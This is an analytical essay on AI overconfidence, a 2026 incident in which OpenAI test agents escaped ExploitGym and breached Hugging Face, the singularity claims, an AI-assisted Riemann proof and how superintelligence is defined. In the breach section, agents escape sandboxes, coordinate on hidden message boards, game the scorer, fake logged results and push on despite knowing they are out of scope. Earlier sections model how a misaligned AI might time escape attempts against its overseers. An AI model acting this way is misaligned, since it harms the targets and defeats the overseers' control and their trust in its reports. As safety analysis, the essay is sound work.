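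Studies from 2026 found the same tendency in AI agents, models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents after they finished a task whether they had succeeded. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict whether they would succeed before starting, from the task description alone. It used two sets of command-line tasks, the second harder than the first.

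| Model | When it made the estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | After finishing | 55 points (77% expected, 22% actual) |
| GLM-5.2 | Before starting | 13 points, or 15 on the harder tasks |
| Tmax-9B | Before starting | 22 points, or 24 on the harder tasks |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before starting | 38 points, or 41 on the harder tasks |

GLM-5.2, which is much larger than the other two models in *Blind Spots*, was the least overconfident. All three gave lower estimates of their performance on the harder tasks, but those estimates were still too high. The agents in the earlier study became better calibrated when the researchers told them to look for bugs in the work. The 55-point gap is the largest that study reports, not a typical result.

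Not all models are overconfident, either. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) asked two leading models to judge facts about road accidents from police reports and compared their probabilities with human labels. One model had a calibration error of about 0.3 percentage points, while the other had an error of more than 2 points and overstated how often things had happened. The study concludes that calibration depends on the model. Extracting facts from a report is a narrow task, though, and a model that does it well may still misjudge its chances of breaking into a computer.

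Low reliability is a separate problem from misjudged confidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI agents still fail roughly one attempt in three. An agent that expects to fail that often can plan for it by checking its work, asking for help or declining the task.

### One attempt or five

Suppose an AI system could attempt something its overseers would prevent, such as copying itself to a computer they don't control, and failure would set back its goals four times as much as success would advance them. It should act only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it estimates the chance at just over 80% when the true figure is 20%, which is close to the worst gap in the agent study, it will act and fail four times out of five, whereas a well-calibrated system would wait.

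The example assumes that the system acts on its estimates, and there is some evidence for this. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimated chances of success. The decisions were poor because those estimates were too high.

A failed attempt gives people a warning if they notice it, but there may be more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that five all fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. An overconfident system is also more likely to try again, because it still rates the next attempt as likely to work.

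How much the warning helps depends on whether people act on it. The table gives the chance that at least one of up to five attempts succeeds, for different probabilities that people stop further attempts after each failure.

| Chance that a failure ends further attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a perfect response leaves the 20% chance that the first attempt succeeds. That risk might be acceptable for a minor data theft, but it is far too high for anything irreversible. A failed attempt can also do serious harm. A system that failed to take control of a power grid could still cause a blackout.

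Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If five copies of a model all try the same fatally flawed plan, they all fail, so five attempts may be little better than one. If the system learns from each failure, it could do much better than 67%. With chances of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on successive attempts, it would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. Riemer and Peter point out that a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so today's systems can't learn the way people do. But they can keep notes, and a good harness makes that easier.

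Smaller errors of judgement give less warning. If a system overestimates its chances by 15 points, roughly as GLM-5.2 did, and acts when its estimate reaches 80%, its true chance is 65%, so the first attempt will probably succeed. With no error, the chance is 80%. Better calibration therefore makes a system with bad intentions more dangerous, at least if its other abilities and its threshold for acting stay the same, because it makes fewer attempts and picks better moments. Morris and colleagues want AGI tests to include calibration for nearly the opposite reason, since a system that knows its limits can ask people for help. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whether the system shares its overseers' goals.

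The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI. A confident wrong answer could ruin a criminal's plan or waste months of laboratory work, but a criminal who can test each answer immediately, for instance by running code, loses very little from the wrong ones.

### Would anyone heed the failures?

A failed attempt protects people only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attempt rather than an ordinary fault, tells the others who run the same system, and accepts what will be lost by stopping. If each step were 80% likely, all four would happen only about 41% of the time, and the chance of a success within five attempts would be about 37%. The figures are made up, but they show how fairly responsible people could still lose most of the benefit of a warning.

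Recognising an attempt is probably the hardest step, because people can interpret the same event in different ways. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Riemer and Peter blamed OpenAI for a gross failure of security governance and rejected the idea that an AI had gone rogue. They said the models were just optimising for the test they had been given. A company that accepted this explanation would repair its test environment. Someone who saw the breach as evidence of what such models will do to reach a goal would want to change the models too.

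Carlsmith's worry about penalties applies here too, because a system that developers penalise for each failure may learn only to wait for better odds. An overseer could tell this apart from a real change by testing the system when it wrongly believes that success is certain.

### Strong in technology, weak in philosophy

People can count failures only if they can eventually tell them from successes. In philosophy they often can't, and this is where AI's uneven abilities worry Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the subject for many years. His *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the idea that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions, as well as solving the technical problem of making AI safe. People might delay new technology until they have made far more philosophical progress, or they might understand philosophical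 reasoning well enough to build it into an AI. Dai considers these options and some in between, and finds none of them easy.

In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai worries that AI will speed up mathematics, coding, technology and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy. Training works best with plenty of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that if AI gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, the result "may be a dangerous combination".

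Dai also thinks AI could make philosophy worse than it would have been without AI. A system might get better at producing plausible arguments and convincing people of them without getting better at finding true ones. It could also persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. In *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discusses "illegible problems", crucial problems that hardly anybody has noticed. A list of the abilities an AI needs to be safe would probably leave those out.

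Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a reason for more optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratories, so once there are huge numbers of capable AIs, it could advance faster than sciences that depend on experiments. The essay accepts that this doesn't show AIs will be good at philosophy. Mathematics needs no laboratories either, and AI has gone from solving about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest tier to almost all of it in little more than a year. But philosophers have no method comparable to checking a proof for finding out whether a brilliant argument, such as one for giving machines control of the future, is sound.

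We also can't measure calibration directly on moral questions, because there is no answer key. We can find out that a model with 77% confidence in its coding solves 22% of the tasks, but nobody can count how often its moral advice is correct. If Dai is right, an AI could do great harm through such advice without failing in a way that people could recognise. It would need to be more persuasive than the people it advised, and they would need to trust it on questions where neither they nor the AI could tell that it was wrong.

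## The Hugging Face breach and danger from strength in one domain

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were very good at hacking but surprisingly bad at judging whether it was necessary, so the breach is a useful test of whether an AI has to be superintelligent to be dangerous.

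The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw that it must use to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block risky hacking and relied on an isolated test environment instead. The agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

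Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an internal software service, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

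| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
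| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and get onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
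| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

So Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own part in the attack only after agents had attacked OpenAI's infrastructure as well.

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers within 13 hours of first running their own commands on one of the company's servers. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According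 to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. To clean up, Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, with agents looking online for solutions instead of solving the tasks. METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat, but concludes that they were mainly looking for information on how the test was scored.

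Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automated check on their work. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

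METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. When it tried to identify each agent's main aim, about 60% were seeking the scorer and 30% the solutions or records. These figures are rough because an AI did the classifying, METR didn't have time to check it closely, and the two aims often overlapped. Both were aimed at getting a better test score, not power over anybody.

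Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own testing, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these probably have no solution, because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. During training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and it did so more often as training went on.

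The agents could tell that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The first obeyed, though both were working alongside agents that were hacking a company. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

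### Evidence that superintelligence isn't necessary

Some people take the breach as proof that an AI can do harm without general superintelligence, and for this kind of harm that seems right. The agents found previously unknown flaws, combined them, and beat a technology company's defences for about two days. Nothing in either investigation suggests that they exceeded humans at virtually everything.

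The agents made a lot of mistakes. They spent days trying to predict when their test environments would restart, and announced patterns that soon turned out to be wrong. Some crashed their own runs with risky experiments. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. According to Newsbeast, Hugging Face told other security professionals that the agents repeated finished work, produced a lot of disconnected text, hallucinated and covered their tracks poorly. But they also adapted quickly and tried thousands of techniques at once.

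That combination matters more than the skill of any one agent. An attacker usually lost very little when an attempt failed, and a successful attempt could help every agent on the board. Once one agent had found working credentials, hundreds of others didn't need to be good at finding them. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. So the bad judgement described in the last section did little to protect Hugging Face. It may even have caused the attack, since agents that understood the test better would have had less reason to go there.

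The breach is hardly a pure case of strength in one domain, though. KataGo can only play Go, whereas these agents could read a research paper, write software, divide up work and persuade each other to take risks. They got in by hacking, but they needed a fair amount of their other abilities to organise 700 attackers. The breach shows that a system with broad but uneven abilities can do real damage. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that can only hack.

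The breach is also evidence about break-ins rather than AI takeover. Hugging Face ended the attack by revoking access, and many of the most important agents had already stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control had shut them down. METR reports no attempt by the agents to survive outside OpenAI's systems.

### Evidence of bad security

The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI progress, saw the breach as a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI's own account strongly supports this view.

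OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company missed or failed to act on repeated signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One internal team noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. They restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

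Hugging Face's defences had gaps too, and some of its users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. Hackers have exploited mistakes like these for decades. Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the lab, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. He may not have intended it, but the comparison also shows that software needs hardly any ability to cause trouble if defences are bad enough. The Morris worm was a short program with virtually no intelligence, and it still disrupted a substantial part of the early internet.

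OpenAI's overseers also shut the agents down quite easily once they were looking. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They then blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July they had stopped all training and use of the research model.

That advantage depends on overseers having records they can trust, and the two investigations are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had successfully faked the result of a command. The two may be describing different logs. The fakes METR found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were meant to fool the automated scorer,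 not people. But METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search records far too long for people to read, and admits that it could have missed subtler cases. The next model may also be better at faking records.

### Why both readings can be right

These explanations are compatible, though people sometimes present them as rivals. Weak safeguards lower the ability a system needs to be dangerous, so either improving the model or neglecting the defences can make it dangerous.

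Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of getting past each control, the controls are independent, and no agent learns from another. The table gives the chance that at least one agent gets past every control.

| Independent controls | 7 agents try | 700 agents try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 50% |

The agents are equally capable in every cell. A breach would be unlikely at a laboratory with three good controls and few agents that try to escape, but almost certain at one with a single control and 700 such agents. The number that try can also change by as much as the hundredfold difference between the two columns. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products.

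The real numbers are unknown, and assuming independence makes the defenses look stronger than they were. In the breach, agents shared what they learned and used a single internal service both to communicate and to reach the internet. Two controls that fail together are little better than one, which is why OpenAI now wants several overlapping controls, so that an agent that defeats one still has to defeat the others.

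Ability still matters. A test environment that is adequate for a model that gives up after an hour may be useless against one that keeps looking for days and can find flaws nobody has reported. OpenAI says it balanced security and convenience based on how it understood the threat at the time. The threat then grew, and a setup that might once have passed for ordinary security became inadequate even though nobody had changed it.

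OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR, citing the UK government's AI Security Institute, says other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If the failure was ordinary, that is partly because such failures are common, which is not very reassuring. Even if the threshold for danger falls only when companies are careless, it is still low if many companies are careless.

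Defenders can also accidentally lower the level of capability an AI needs to be dangerous. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the malicious code because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They say this work would usually take days. A company without that option would have been slower, so the same agents would have been more dangerous to it.

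### Danger levels for particular domains

AI companies already define dangerous capabilities one domain at a time. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, using tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026.

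Anthropic has separate levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with producing known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which is harder. A model could reach either level while being mediocre at hacking, and Astra's cyber level doesn't depend on whether it can help anyone make a pathogen. None of these levels requires superintelligence, or even AGI.

OpenAI's Critical level depends partly on how well targets are defended, so if companies improve their defenses, a model has to be more capable to qualify. But the level is little help in judging whether a particular laboratory can contain a particular model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous enough to break into a real company, but exposed credentials helped them get in, so their success doesn't by itself prove that they would have met the Critical definition.

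Measuring these levels is risky. To find out how good a model is at hacking, a company has to let it hack something, preferably with the safeguards off and plenty of time, in a test environment that must withstand abilities nobody has measured yet. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to decide what safeguards its models would need, and the agents got out before it had the answer. A company can reduce this risk without knowing how close a model is to superintelligence, by containing each new model as if it were considerably better than the last one and stopping the test at the first sign of an escape.

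## The 2026 claims that the singularity has arrived

In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk said that the singularity had arrived, citing hacking by AI systems as part of his evidence. By then the heads of several AI companies had made similar claims, usually without saying which sense of "singularity" they meant.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar claim a year earlier. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog essay dated 10 June (Altman, 2025). A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, which is also what people who work on AI usually mean by "takeoff". He added that humanity was "close to building" digital superintelligence, so he wasn't claiming that anyone had built it.

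Altman's evidence included systems that were already "smarter than people in many ways" and that let their users produce much more. Some of those users do AI research, so AI was helping to improve AI. In that weak sense, a takeoff may well have begun. But this doesn't show that anyone had passed a point of no return, because people can stop using a productive tool. According to Fortune, Altman also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". The mathematics of 2026 supports that forecast, but someone could have made it without believing in a singularity.

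In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. This is the most cautious of the claims and also the hardest to test, because it is true only if a singularity follows, and the rapid progress of 2026 could either lead to one or level off.

Musk's statement came in July. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* paraphrases a post in which he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. The article defines the singularity as the point beyond which humans can't predict how the technology will advance, and by that definition his evidence was thin. The results exceeded what many people had assumed AI could do, but they don't show that its progress has become unpredictable in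 general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test designed to find out how well they could hack.

A few weeks later, in August, Altman said the singularity had been reached. The Week paraphrases him too, and defines the singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. The claim has some support, since human reviewers at Anthropic already couldn't keep up with the code its models wrote. But people were still choosing the direction of the research, and The Week quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who saw "no evidence" of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Altman had also said a year earlier that humanity was past the event horizon. If he meant Vinge's event horizon, which is the singularity, he had already made the same claim.

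### A proof that nobody fully understands

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that every zero of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of one half. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that this means prime numbers never stray too far from their expected pattern. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis.

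Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, in which they certify both the proof and the way the code states the hypothesis.

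They had to verify the theorem's wording separately, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem but not that the theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Loeffler and Stoll had described Mathlib's version more than a year and a half earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.

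A proof can also pass Lean's checks by relying on an added assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks, in which he found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a bug in Lean, the communities ran several separately written checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

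So there is very little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. The checks also cover a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader versions mathematicians have proposed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this doesn't mean that anyone has found an error. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do.

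The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof yet. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026), said that we don't yet know why the theorem is true. Alpöge admits in a footnote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

It is also unclear how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar result in a simpler setting with a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude supplied the right number of them. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has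 the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Nobody has shown how much Claude would have achieved with an average mathematician.

### From one theorem to superintelligence

On 22 November, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). El Cronista (2026) notes that the post named no model and gave no evidence. But Musk was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, and the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence.

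The proof can't establish superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains of interest. Even if Yates is right that AI has now overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", that is only one domain. Musk's second sentence needs a further step, which Vinge would have accepted because he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show that machines can do this.

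Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to supply that step in an essay he posted the same day. He argued that the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than AI research, so models that can help prove it will also be able to automate AI research and improve themselves. This assumes that anyone who can do a harder task can also do every easier one. The models of 2026 don't fit this assumption, since they beat people at some parts of AI research but do badly at complex debugging. The two fields also differ in how ideas are checked. Lean can reject a faulty step in a proof without an experiment, whereas researchers may have to train a new model to find out whether an idea for training models works.

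*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Yudkowsky's more careful conclusion that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. That seems plausible for the parts of AI research with quick, cheap tests. How much of the field has such tests is an empirical question that the proof doesn't answer.

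Musk's best evidence may be how badly people predicted the proof. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected it in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested "maybe 2050". When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". But Matt Schwartz won a $200 bet, made at even odds in December 2024, that a proof would exist by the end of 2026. Forecasters missed the date of one event by about nine years, whereas Vinge's event horizon would require their methods to fail for events of every kind.

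Everyone who made these claims had a commercial reason to do so. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Wang all lead AI businesses that gain when investors expect rapid progress. Meta's models trailed its rivals' when Wang wrote that superintelligence was coming. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, though he called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false.

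But a claim isn't false because somebody profits from it, so it is sensible to ask for evidence that other people can check. The Lean files are an unusually good example, because anyone with enough computing power can run them again. The claim of "unequivocal super intelligence" can't be checked this way. Some sceptics also have a financial interest. Jensen Huang, who called talk of the singularity "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips and could lose business if fear of AI led to limits on it. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development that same week, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

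### The replies

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the reply in full. LeCun pointed out that we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that we don't have robots that can do what an eight-year-old does without training.

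This works against Bostrom's definition if driving and handling objects count as cognitive domains of interest, and it would be odd to exclude them all. But LeCun combines a standard for what a system can eventually do with one for how quickly it learns. A car that drove better than any human everywhere, but needed billions of hours of data to learn, would meet only the first. Some critics of his post pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Seventeen years is still far less than billions of hours, so the first objection narrows the gap in learning speed but doesn't close it. The second doesn't show that the cars can drive everywhere.

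Gary Marcus had replied to the summer claims before the proof existed. He complained that none of the company heads had "actually defined what they mean", a fair criticism that also applies to Musk's November post. He said the singularity is usually supposed to be a step beyond AGI, and he found the idea that AI had passed that point "laughable". He also saw no age of abundance. Nor did he think technological growth was beyond human control, because we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". The July breach partly supports him on control. OpenAI stopped its agents within hours of learning what they were doing, but it took more than a week to find out.

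Marcus tests for AGI with ten tasks that he devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which an AI has to do at least as well as the best human experts. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The list is better than leaving AGI undefined because an AI can fail it. The Riemann proof is arguably a discovery of that calibre, although mathematics has no Nobel prize and Alpöge supplied the approach. The proof doesn't show that an AI can write the screenplays or the briefs. An AI may therefore have done the task that sounds hardest while the others remain open, as one would expect from a system with uneven abilities.

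The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that the feeling of being at a critical point, which is often offered as evidence, is worthless for that purpose. On an exponential curve, he said, the way ahead always looks "impossibly steep" and the past looks flat. If an ability doubles every year and stands at 100 today, it was 50 a year ago and will be 200 in a year. Ten years from now it will be 102,400, having been 51,200 the year before, and it will reach 204,800 the year after. Graphs of these two periods, each scaled to fit the page, look exactly the same.

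That refutes any argument from the steepness of a chart, but it doesn't show that the singularity hasn't arrived. It also applies only to exponential growth. If growth were hyperbolic, each doubling would take measurably less time than the last. People would need to see several doublings to be sure, because a single shorter one might only mean that progress had moved from one exponential curve to a steeper one. Seth thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

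Bostrom gave a different reason why people might miss it. Someone who falls into a black hole will "glide over" the event horizon without noticing, even though they can no longer get back out. If the singularity is a point of no return, people can't tell from ordinary daily life whether they have passed it. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

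Bostrom also made testable claims. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but said that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories is consistent with this. The lack of continual learning would slow an intelligence explosion but might not prevent one, because developers can put the lessons of one model into the training of the next. If AI took over that job too, successive models could keep improving even if none of them learned from experience as it worked.

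### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Some of these arguments would end if both sides adopted the same definition. Others would become clearer and carry on.

| Dispute | What a shared definition would settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and LeCun on whether superintelligence exists | LeCun is right if it must cover nearly every domain. Musk has a case if one very hard domain is enough. | Whether the methods that worked in mathematics will work for driving and robots |
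| Altman and Marcus on whether the singularity has arrived | Altman has a case if very fast change is enough. Marcus is right if it takes abilities beyond AGI or growth beyond human control. | How much AI research can go on without people, and how soon that will change |
| Wang and Bostrom on how close AI is to improving itself | Very little, because they mean roughly the same thing | Whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research, and how much the lack of continual learning matters |

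The first two disputes are largely about wording where they concern the present. Musk presumably knows that robots can't do everything a child can, and LeCun didn't deny that the proof was correct. They disagree about the future, but the word "superintelligence" makes this hard to see because LeCun isn't denying the same thing Musk is announcing. The third dispute is the most useful, since experiments could settle it. For example, researchers could give a model that excels at proofs a series of unsolved problems in AI research and see how much human help it needs.

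Crowcroft suspects that some of the confusion is deliberate. He told Live Science that the hype mixes up the singularity with AGI and with uploading human minds to computers, which he called "total gibberish right now". Even if the confusion is unintended, a word with this many meanings lets someone make a dramatic claim and then retreat to a modest one when challenged.

### Danger with or without a singularity

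Even if Marcus is right that the singularity won't happen this decade, the agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Being able to do any of the three tasks described above would not have made them better at breaking in.

Even if Musk is right, the proof itself hurts nobody. Yates doesn't expect it to lead directly to any new technology, and although prime numbers are important in cryptography, the proof doesn't give anyone a way to break codes. An attacker whose method depended on the Riemann hypothesis could already have assumed it was true and tried the method.

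Yudkowsky, who is as worried about AI as anyone, accepts that the proof isn't deadly in itself. He compares it to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. He fears what the same production line might make next. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns particular abilities, such as hacking or AI research. People can test for those abilities, and compare them with the defences they would meet, without deciding whether to call any of this the singularity.

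The proof also shows how people can oversee a system that is better than they are at a task. Claude outpaced Alpöge, the mathematician directing it, which is the situation the relative threshold describes. But he didn't have to match Claude or even understand its argument, because a much simpler program could check every step. The checkers should have rejected any false step, whether Claude made it by mistake or on purpose. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

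This protection depends on being able to state precisely what the system is supposed to achieve. Mathematicians had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it, but nobody has one for tasks such as "keep this hospital's network safe" or "give the minister good advice". On such tasks, a system that outpaces its overseers could be wrong or dishonest without failing any check.

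## What a legal ban on superintelligence would cover

Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence has to define it precisely, especially if people could go to prison for building it. By late 2026, American campaigners and politicians had proposed several definitions. One is broad enough to cover every spam filter, while some others probably cover no existing system.

### The competing definitions

The Statement on Superintelligence is a public appeal that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is about as broad as Bostrom's, and it makes clear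 that the system has to outperform even the best humans. "Significantly" and "essentially" are vague, but this does little harm in a public appeal, which no court will enforce.

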